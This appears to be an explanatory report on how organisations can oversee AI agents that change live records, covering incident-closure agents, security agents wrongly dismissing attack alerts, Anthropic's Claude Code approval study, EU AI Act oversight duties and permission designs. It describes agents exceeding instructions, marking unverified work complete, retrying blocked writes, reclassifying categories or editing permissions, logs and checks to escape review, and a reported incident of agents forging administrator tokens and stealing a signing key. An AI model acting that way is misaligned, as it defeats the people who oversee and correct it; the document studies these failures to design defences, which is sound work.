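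Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause in 55% of cases involving infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but in only 25% of those involving experiment rollouts. Its conclusions are therefore a good starting point for an engineer, but shouldn't be enough on their own to set a record to "cause found".

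Even without write access, such an agent may save a lot of time. Among teams that had supplied their own diagnostic procedures, incidents handled with Diviner's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Ghosh and colleagues note that the comparison is observational, so differences in staffing or kinds of incident may explain some of the gap. In a controlled comparison using the same underlying model, adding Diviner's procedures and controls raised the score for identifying exact causes by 11 percentage points.

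Diviner's procedures are live records too, since later investigations depend on them. The system can propose a change to a procedure, and software then tests the change by replaying past incidents with the old and new versions. The procedure's owner sees the differences and any results that got worse before deciding whether to accept the change. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Diviner can draw a possible cause from a past incident, but it can use only current evidence to support that cause. This limits the damage from an old record that somebody closed with the wrong cause.

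Of the 22 comparable systems that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only give advice and six choose their own searches but change nothing. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, can make changes. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. STRATUS investigates with read-only agents and makes repairs with a separate agent that can roll back its changes. No controlled test has measured either system's outcomes in production.

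When separate agents handle investigation and repair, an instruction planted in a log can't make the investigator restart a server. It could still lead the investigator to a false diagnosis that the repair agent acts on, so the repair agent's limits also matter. The repair agent's report of success shouldn't count as verification, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a successful API response doesn't show that the service has recovered. Another process should measure the service after the repair and submit that measurement as evidence.

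### How often agents dismiss real attacks

The best measurements of wrong closures come from computer security, where teams sort large numbers of alerts and may never revisit the ones they dismiss. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity containing a staged attack. They gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, and let the agents search the logs before dismissing each alert or passing it to an analyst. Five common agent designs using GPT-4.1 dismissed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts.

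Empty searches contributed to many of the wrong dismissals. In one design, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18%) came from the attack. Asking an agent to review its own decision in the same session made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

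Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that requires more evidence for a dismissal than the other designs did. One agent investigates and commits to a decision, and a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third agent judges the dispute and may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or if the search was complete enough to justify closing the alert. AIDA dismissed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs, and nearly all of those it sent were real attacks.

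The 3.1% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, and two web-scanning detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the 40–70% range may overstate how often current models fail.

The problem persists with newer models. In November 2026, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models in a simulated company. The models removed 90% of the false alarms but also lost 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed rule that sends every high-risk alert to analysts without using the model. The model can close a lower-risk alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. With this rule and Gemini 4, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model decided the other 25 cases and lost none, but it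 lost four attacks when Canale repeated the test in new simulations.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses in security work, as it can at a nuclear plant. In one of the two test sets in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate but missed one of the five real attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate how often it misses them.

A model trained on analysts' past decisions can learn to repeat their wrong closures, and a test that treats those decisions as correct won't count the repeated mistakes as errors. *CORTEX* (2025) reports low miss rates for systems of this kind and mentions an earlier one, AACT, that learned from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts. Nuclear screening tools that learn from old committee decisions have the same weakness.

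### What a closure proposal should contain

An agent can prepare a closure without permission to make it. For the payment failure, its candidate artifact might look like this, with invented details:

```text
Proposal: close incident 2291, checkout timeouts (record version 14)
Harm stopped: yes, response times normal since 3 March, 14:10
Cause found: yes, cache in payment release 7.3 grows without limit
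  Evidence: memory graphs, code change, effect of the rollback
Fix verified: yes, release 7.4 ran for 7 days with steady memory
  Evidence: load test, measurements from two evening peaks
Unresolved: Dublin logs, 13:40 to 14:00 (search timed out)
Approver: payments on-call lead, who did not write release 7.4
Reopen if: memory rises for 6 hours without a break,
  or more than 1% of payments time out,
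  or anyone deploys release 7.3 again
```

Each piece of evidence should link to the original data and state the search and time range that produced it. The surrounding software should use its own log to list failed searches under "Unresolved", so the agent can't leave them out. The approver then decides whether the gap matters. If the Dublin logs could point to a different cause, the record stays open until somebody retrieves them. If not, the approver can accept the gap, and the record shows who did so.

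The approver needs authority over the service and should not be the person who wrote the fix. The version number lets the executor reject the proposal if the record has since changed, for example because a customer reported another timeout.

The reopening conditions matter most because they help expose wrong closures. A monitoring program outside the agent's control should check them and automatically reopen the record when one is met. Reopening doesn't need prior approval because a mistaken reopening takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. If a problem has no continuous measurement to monitor, as with a worn valve at a nuclear plant, the conditions could be a second report about the same valve or a poor result at its next inspection.

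### Reviewing every closure or a sample

If people reviewed all 9,877 unflagged reports at the nuclear plant in the earlier example, it would take them about 1,650 hours a year, assuming ten minutes per report. That is roughly one full-time job, and a reviewer who sees almost nothing but sound closures is likely to tire. Checking a random sample of 600 would take 100 hours.

The size of the sample depends on the error rate the plant wants to detect. Suppose 0.5% of closures are wrong. The probability that a random closure is sound is then 0.995, and the probability that n of them are all sound is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure, this has to fall to 0.05:

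n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

A sample of about 600 is therefore enough to detect a fault that affects one closure in 200. It is much less use against rare errors:

| Wrong closures among 9,877 | Chance that a sample of 600 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 49 (0.5%) | 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 47% |
| 2 (0.02%) | 12% |

The plant would have to check about 7,700 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two important reports in the example. Sampling can show that the screening process has gone badly wrong, but it does little to protect any particular record. A person should therefore review every closure where a single mistake could cause serious harm. Full review also makes sense where the cause is unknown or the case for closing rests on searches that found nothing, and sampling can cover the rest.

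EPRI recommends sampling 5–10% of automated decisions in the long term, and more when a system is new or has just changed. A sample of 600 is about 6% of the year's closures. But if the plant retrains its model every quarter, a yearly sample mixes the results of four models. Testing each model to the same standard would require checking more than a fifth of all closures.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If 0.5% of closures are wrong, a sample of 600 should contain about three. A reviewer who mistakenly objects to 1% of sound closures would wrongly flag about six more, so a second person needs to settle the disagreements. EPRI also recommends that reviewers not know which reports belong to the sample, since they might otherwise defer to the software or check more carefully than usual.

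When a sample reveals a wrong closure, the plant should correct the record, stop automatic closures of the same kind, and look for similar errors. EPRI recommends an emergency stop for halting the closures. If the system has stored the model version, threshold and input data with every decision, as EPRI also advises, staff can list the closures that the same version made on similar reports and reopen them for review.

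## What human approval catches in the Claude Code study

A reviewer protects a live record only from the errors they notice. In 2026 Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous request from Claude Code, its coding agent, which had usually asked the user before running commands. Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated check could safely replace these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results and announces the replacement.

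### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

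They stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its "auto mode" classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them.

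Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people rather than the same person fresh and tired. Testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. An organisation with a long approval queue faces the same practical problem whatever the cause.

### How much people add to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

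| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks stop 943 commands (89.6%), so adding a person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

People caught six of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5%, but stopped 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or about 15%. If people and the classifier failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the misses, or about 16. The most likely reason for the difference is that some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others, to both people and software. Multiplying the two miss rates will therefore underestimate how much gets past both checks.

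The size of the overlap is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same commands, the 116 misses might come from only a few of them.

### Twenty wrong writes in a thousand

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to live records and 20 of them are wrong. The figure of 20 is an assumption, chosen to make the rates easier to compare. If the study's catch rates applied, the results would be:

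| Check | Catch rate | Wrong writes stopped | Wrong writes that go live |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| People, average | 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Classifier | 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Classifier and people | 89.6% | 17.9 | 2.1 |

If one person answered all 1,000 prompts in one sitting, 95% of them would fall in the third row. At that row's catch rate, approval would reduce the share of wrong changes from 2% to 1.9%.

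A check can also stop sound changes. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless prompts the testers refused. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about four of the 980 sound writes.

These rates may not carry over to labels or manifests, because the study tested shell commands. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so hostile text in a web page or file doesn't reach it through them. A command that deletes shared storage looks dangerous from this input, but one that changes the label on photograph 20817 from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" looks harmless even if the new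 label is wrong, and the classifier can't check the label because it never receives the photograph.

Many changes to records wouldn't reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check because people can review those edits later through version control. If a deployment manifest is in that folder, the classifier won't catch any wrong lines the agent writes in it, so the protection has to come from the pull request and the checks on it.

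The rate for human reviewers could be higher or lower. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong label looks like any other label. But the testers had no stake in the code, and a maintainer who knows the system and will have to repair it may read more closely. A reviewer who sees the photograph beside both labels also has better information than someone reading a command.

An experiment with a different kind of prompt produced a much higher rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.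 Excessive actions were also common, and there were too few prompts to cause much fatigue. Any of these differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate.

The catch rate also varied widely within Yan's group. About 79% of participants refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport. Both actions exceeded the task, but the call probably looked helpful. An average catch rate may not show how often people catch a particular kind of mistake, especially one that looks helpful.

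### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were sound. Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

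Users treat plans differently. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual prompts.

People may read plans more carefully than permission prompts. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before work starts, whereas a prompt shows one step, often in the middle of something else. The command in a prompt may also reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompts were uninformative in 31.

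Plans may also need changing more often than individual commands. A user can reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or does more than they want. Once they have agreed on an approach, most of the commands that carry it out will be acceptable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting an entire approach. Many rejected plans were probably rejected because of their approach.

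If people caught faulty plans at the experiment's rate of 13.6% and rejected plans for no other reason, they would reject at most 13.6% of plans, even if every plan were faulty. They actually reject 39%, so they either notice more in plans or reject many for reasons such as taste, which require no search for hidden dangers. Both are probably true. Researchers could measure how much more people notice in plans by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some testers and in a command prompt for others, then comparing the catch rates.

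A reviewer who reads a plan carefully still checks only what the plan describes. Someone who approves a plan to correct 500 labels has agreed to the method but hasn't checked each correction, such as the new label for photograph 20817. When one approval covers a whole campaign, each write therefore still needs limits. Similarly, one approval for many npm packages doesn't show that anyone inspected them all.

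### Replacing routine prompts

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by not asking users to approve routine actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default. If auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

The experiment strongly supports this for commands like the ones it tested. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have been doing different work. But it agrees with the experiment and comes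 from people working on their own projects.

The classifier did somewhat worse on mistakes agents had made in real work. In the earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's history. This is a serious weakness for live records, where the right to make a change often depends on who approved it and for what purpose. Software can check exactly whether an approval is signed and has a matching digest, without relying on a model to infer consent from a conversation.

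Repeated attempts are another concern. Auto mode returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent made three attempts at the same wrong write and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 11%, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30

In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block. Still, a gate for live records should link each new proposal to any earlier refusal, so a reviewer can see when the agent is trying again.

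### Making human review rarer and better informed

The alternative is to keep human approval but ask for it less often and give approvers more information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision the user has already approved. It proposes asking people mainly when the agent needs wider permissions or when it is unclear whether an action is authorised. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, adds that approvers should see the evidence and how uncertain it is. It warns that repeated requests with little information encourage routine approval.

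Developers' accounts of their own habits partly support this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. But a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people can lose attention without realising it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that they often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

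What reviewers look at seems to matter as much as how careful they are in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. The survey can't show that diffs cause this care, since careful people may be more likely to open them.

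Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling approvers about past incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review closely.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In another of Yan's groups, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked around 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action.

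The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them. In a third group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no improvement on the 59.6% blocked by people who saw everything. But these sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, too short to test whether fewer prompts would help someone who would otherwise face hundreds.

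In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps. A new, clearer display reduced the time they spent finding errors. A check at the end of a task may also come too late to prevent a lot of wasted work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a trade-off between the fixed effort of reviewing each action and the expected effort of diagnosing and redoing a failed task.

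### Dividing the work between software and people

The two approaches are compatible. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing Claude's actions themselves rather than rely on the classifier. Its earlier post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. The experiment measured how testers responded to a stream of prompts, so it doesn't show how well an engineer reviews one important change.

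As with GitHub's labels and closures, people can limit their review to changes where a mistake would be serious. Reviewing 1,000 proposals for 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If 50 of them are high-stakes, reviewing only those for five minutes each takes just over four hours. Five minutes is enough to open a photograph or read a Terraform plan, but nobody has shown how much the extra time would raise the catch rate.

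An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in its review queue, much as Anthropic planted commands. The executor would keep a hidden list of the planted proposals and block them from being promoted, even after approval. If reviewers caught 48 out of 60, their catch rate would be 80%, give or take about ten percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a plausible wrong label or a test result from another version, because a test with obvious mistakes would overstate the protection that review provides.

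### Approving work that nobody has checked

Approvers would be better informed if they knew whether anyone had tested the proposed change. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined this in records of 45 sessions of real work with a coding agent. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and an estimated 23.4% of these ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, and 57.8% of these had no check between the edit and the change of status.

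All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't see tests that the developer ran outside the agent, which would make the estimate too high. But they counted a check even if it failed, so an episode they classed as verified might contain broken code.

An approver who sees only "task complete" can't tell which changes were tested. The gate should accept only a passing test of the exact version proposed, because results from an earlier version are out of date, like stale evidence in a safety case. The approver can then focus on whether it was the right test.

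### The lack of long-term studies

Anthropic's figures come from single sessions, so they don't show whether an approver whose catch rate has fallen to 5% recovers after a night's sleep, or how someone performs after a year of approving changes that are nearly always sound. Few people have studied such effects. Bilal and colleagues reviewed research on agents in network and IT operations up to 28 August 2026 and found no study that focused on how people work with such an agent over the long term.

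Like fatigue, the effect on operators' skill is unmeasured. If operators stop diagnosing faults themselves, they may lose the skill they need to recognise a bad diagnosis, and less experienced staff may never acquire it. Bilal and colleagues suggest regular manual exercises and training on replays of past incidents. Both are sensible, but nobody yet knows how often operators would need them.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

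Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

*Article 14 human oversight* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, detect unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to override or interrupt the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

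Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. But for certain biometric identification systems, as DATUREX quotes the rule, the organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a prompt before every action might still not meet the requirement if the person answering has too little time or information to oversee the system effectively.

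None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review reports. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028.

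The duty also covers fewer agents than it may seem to. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that these rules govern a high-risk system while it is operating and don't automatically extend to the tools developers used to build another product. An agent that corrects labels for a pedestrian detector isn't necessarily covered just because the finished detector is. Each organisation has to determine whether its use is high-risk, and whether it counts as the system's provider or the organisation using it.

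## Permissions for one agent that works with all five records

Whatever the law requires, an organisation must divide its approvers' limited attention among many kinds of change. Suppose a company runs 300 small robots that deliver groceries along pavements, and one agent maintains their software and data. The agent corrects labels on the photographs that train the robots' person detector, registers new versions of the detector, edits the manifest that sets which version the robots run, updates the safety case and prepares incidents for closure.

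Access to all five records makes the agent more useful, because it can trace an incident back to a mislabelled photograph. It also lets the agent carry one mistake into several records, which then appear to confirm each other. If the agent mislabels photographs in the test set, a faulty detector may score well, and the agent can then cite that score in the registry and the safety case.

### A row of permissions for each record

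| Record | May read | May propose | Automatic checks | Approver | Executor | Undoing a promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset label | Photographs, labels, labelling guide | New label with a reason | Permitted label, current label unchanged | Labelling lead, or an independent tester for test photographs | Dataset service | Restore the label, find and retrain affected detectors |
| Registry entry | Model files, test results | New version, status pending | Matching digest, provenance, tests of this version | Engineer who didn't train it | Registry service | Withdraw the version, restore the previous one |
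| Deployment manifest | Manifest, robots' current versions | Edit that names a digest | Computed plan, no deletions, limited number of robots | Release engineer | Synchronisation program | Restore the old manifest, confirm each robot has changed back |
| Safety case | Claims, evidence, objections | Evidence, changes to claims | Source may support the claim, version matches, objections intact | Safety engineer who didn't run the tests | Document service | Restore the revision, review decisions that relied on it |
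| Incident status | Logs, past incidents | Closure with reopening conditions | Record unchanged, failed searches listed, recovery measured | Service owner who didn't write the fix | Incident service | Reopen, look for repeat failures |

Each executor has its own credential, so an attacker who takes over the dataset service can't change the manifest. The independent tester in the first row breaks the chain of self-supporting errors, as long as the tester labels the photographs without seeing the agent's suggestions.

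The last column covers more than restoring the record because the effects of a wrong entry can continue after the entry is corrected, as with photograph 20817. For example, a robot that is switched off when the company restores the manifest keeps the faulty detector until it reconnects.

### Removing a tool, narrowing it or adding a checkpoint

Safin and Balta propose six tactics for agents in regulated settings and give a question for choosing each one. Applied to the robots, they look like this:

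| Tactic | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | The task doesn't need it | No tool for deleting incidents |
| Fence a tool | The task needs it, but it reaches too far | Label changes in one dataset only |
| Stage writes | The write changes an authoritative record and is hard to undo | Manifest edits wait on a branch |
| Add a checkpoint | A person should review the step however good the output looks | Review of every safety claim |
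| Escalate | Reliability varies and software can detect doubtful cases | Blurred photographs go to an annotator |
| Delegate | Another agent can reliably do a well-defined part without sign-off | A second agent summarises crash logs |

It makes sense to start by limiting the agent's tools, because nobody has to review the use of a tool that the agent doesn't have, whereas a checkpoint takes up someone's time whenever the agent reaches it. Escalation takes less of people's time than a checkpoint, but it depends on a sign of doubt. It doesn't catch confident mistakes, so it can't replace the checkpoint on safety claims. Unlike the other tactics, delegation gives an agent work that a person might have done.

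One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public office where an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible department. The designers blocked the agent from unrelated operations. Once the classifier was accurate enough, they did without a checkpoint before sending and had the system escalate low-confidence documents to an expert. They decided against staging because the recipients could correct a misdirected document. If the agent had written to an authoritative case record, they would have staged the write.

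That reasoning works for routing mistakes but not for disclosure, because nobody can unsend an email. If a document contains a citizen's medical details, the wrong department has already seen them by the time it forwards the message. The designers' choice is sound only where everyone who might receive a document by mistake is allowed to read it.

### When an agent may write directly

Some writes don't need staging or approval. An agent can reasonably write directly if three conditions hold:

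- Someone can quickly restore the old entry and repair anything derived from it.
- A mistake would reach only a few people or systems, and the team knows which ones.
- The team would normally find and repair the mistake before others use the record.

The third condition compares three times:

time to find a mistake + time to repair it < time until someone uses the record

Approval can't substitute for the first condition because, as Safin and Balta point out, whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

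The agent can directly add a tag that marks a photograph as "blurred" so that annotators look at it first. Removing the tag takes seconds, only the annotators see it, and no training job reads it. The worst likely outcome of a wrong tag is that someone opens a sharp photograph a day early. By the same rule, the agent can directly add objections to the safety case and reopen incidents.

Training labels are a borderline case. Suppose an annotator checks all the week's label changes every Thursday, and a training job copies the dataset every Friday evening. If the agent changes 40 labels on Monday, the annotator can restore any wrong ones before the copy, so direct writing is acceptable. It is not acceptable for a label changed on Friday afternoon, because the job would copy that label before the annotator checked it. If the annotator checked only ten of Monday's changes, direct writing would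 not be acceptable for the other 30 either.

In effect, the working dataset has become a staging area and the Friday copy is the live record, so the copying program should leave out unchecked changes. The agent shouldn't write test labels directly, because an engineer may compute a score from them within minutes.

### Approving a campaign once

A person can also approve a series of actions in advance. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose and interpreted measurements in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto. The chemists wanted to know which of six oxidant systems produced the most of an organic dye. They prepared 28 small reaction wells, and the agent decided which well's contents to inject into an analytical instrument next.

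Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits from the researcher's requirements. The researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of permitted wells, then separately switched on the agent's ability to act. After that, the agent did not need approval for individual measurements. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

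Software still checked every request. It refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, including one injection requested before the researcher had switched on execution and three for wells already in the queue. No request used an unapproved method. These checks controlled access to the instrument but didn't assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

The approval process was weak when the plan changed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The campaign used only 20 injections, but anyone relying on the original approval would have had the wrong limit. Eleven single injections made before the approval also didn't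 count towards the limit.

The robot company could use the same kind of approval for a campaign to correct up to 500 labels of wheelchair users. The approval would fix the purpose, the model version, the instructions, the list of photographs and the limit of 500, and the executor would refuse anything outside them. Any amendment would be a new candidate with its own approval. An annotator should still check a sample of the labels before promotion and pause the campaign if too many are wrong. Liu and colleagues haven't tested this kind of trigger for pausing, or their emergency stop, in a real campaign.

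### Routine edits in PegasusAI Studio

The scientific computing platform PegasusAI Studio allows routine project edits but prompts users for approval before the agent writes elsewhere in their home directory. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* that such a write could change the agent's own permission settings, for example through its configuration file or the shell profile, a list of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

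The agent also always needs approval to submit a workflow to the shared computers, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. This makes sense because a submission runs all the edits the agent has made without asking. When a reconstruction of black-hole images failed twice, the agent found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs.

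The settings are less protected than they could be, because the agent runs under the user's account, which can change those files, and the only safeguard is a prompt. Shell commands can also write files, so turning off prompts for commands may also weaken the rule about locations. For the robots, the permission files should belong to an account that the agent can't use.

Thareja and colleagues haven't removed the approval requirement from any class of actions. They first want evidence that the agent can perform the actions reliably without correction. After a run fails and is rerun, Studio asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, but they had no answers to analyse when they published. The robot company could require similar evidence before it lets the agent write a new kind of record directly.

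### Records the agent must not control

The rule for direct writing never applies to four kinds of record, because a bad write to any of them can disable the means of finding it:

| Record | What an agent could do by changing it |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Give itself a tool that the owner removed |
| Logs | Erase the evidence of a bad write |
| Approval records | Invent a decision or reuse an old one |
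| Checks | Lower a threshold so that its own proposal passes |

An agent may still suggest a change to a check, such as adding a missing label to the permitted list. As with Koch's frozen criteria, the changed check should apply only to later proposals.

These limits are most reliable when enforced outside the agent's software. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, recommends a gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments. The gateway allows only reading by default and allows writing only to named channels. Editing the agent's code or opening a new connection from its computer doesn't lift the restriction. The paper also warns that an approval in an agent's memory must not replace the authorisation record. For example, a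 note that "the safety engineer agreed" might refer to last month's version of the software.

Limits outside the agent can fail too. *Subjects, Not Authors* reports that during OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents exploited a flaw in the package service to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one. They created an administrator account and later stole the key that signed the service's tokens. An approval service with a similar flaw would accept forged approvals, so its signing key needs at least as much protection as the write credentials.

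An agent can also get around a rule without editing it by changing a category the rule mentions. *Subjects, Not Authors* tests this with trade documents whose fields belong to sensitivity classes. One rule hides the names of people and firms. If an agent moves the recipient's name into the class for public trade facts, the rule no longer covers that name, even though its wording hasn't changed. All six reclassifications in the test let through requests that the system had denied. A check that compared only the old and new rules missed all six because the rules were the same.

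The robot company has the same problem if it sends "safety-critical" changes to a safety engineer but not "routine" ones. The agent could relabel the braking software as routine and avoid the engineer's review without changing the approval rules. Changes to how software is categorized therefore need the same approver as changes to the rules.

Designers of document-writing agents haven't paid much attention to this step. *Subjects, Not Authors* inspected four research systems that generate governance documents. Two write data-sharing policies, one matches terms between vocabularies, and one builds formal vocabularies. None had a step, human or automated, that authorises a document for use, and their evaluations measured only the quality of the output.

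This sample is small and selective, and for two of the papers the inspection covered only the abstract and evaluation. The omission isn't a mistake in a research prototype that controls nothing, but it becomes dangerous when an organisation connects such a generator to a live system and treats a high score for quality as permission to publish.

### What an approval record contains

A useful approval record shows what the approver decided and on which version. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a draft standard for such records. For the robots' safety case, a record along those lines might look like this, with invented details:

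```text
Proposal: file braking test 58 under claim 2.1 (digest 41be…)
Decision: approved with an edit
Edit: "stops on pavements" becomes "stops on dry pavements"
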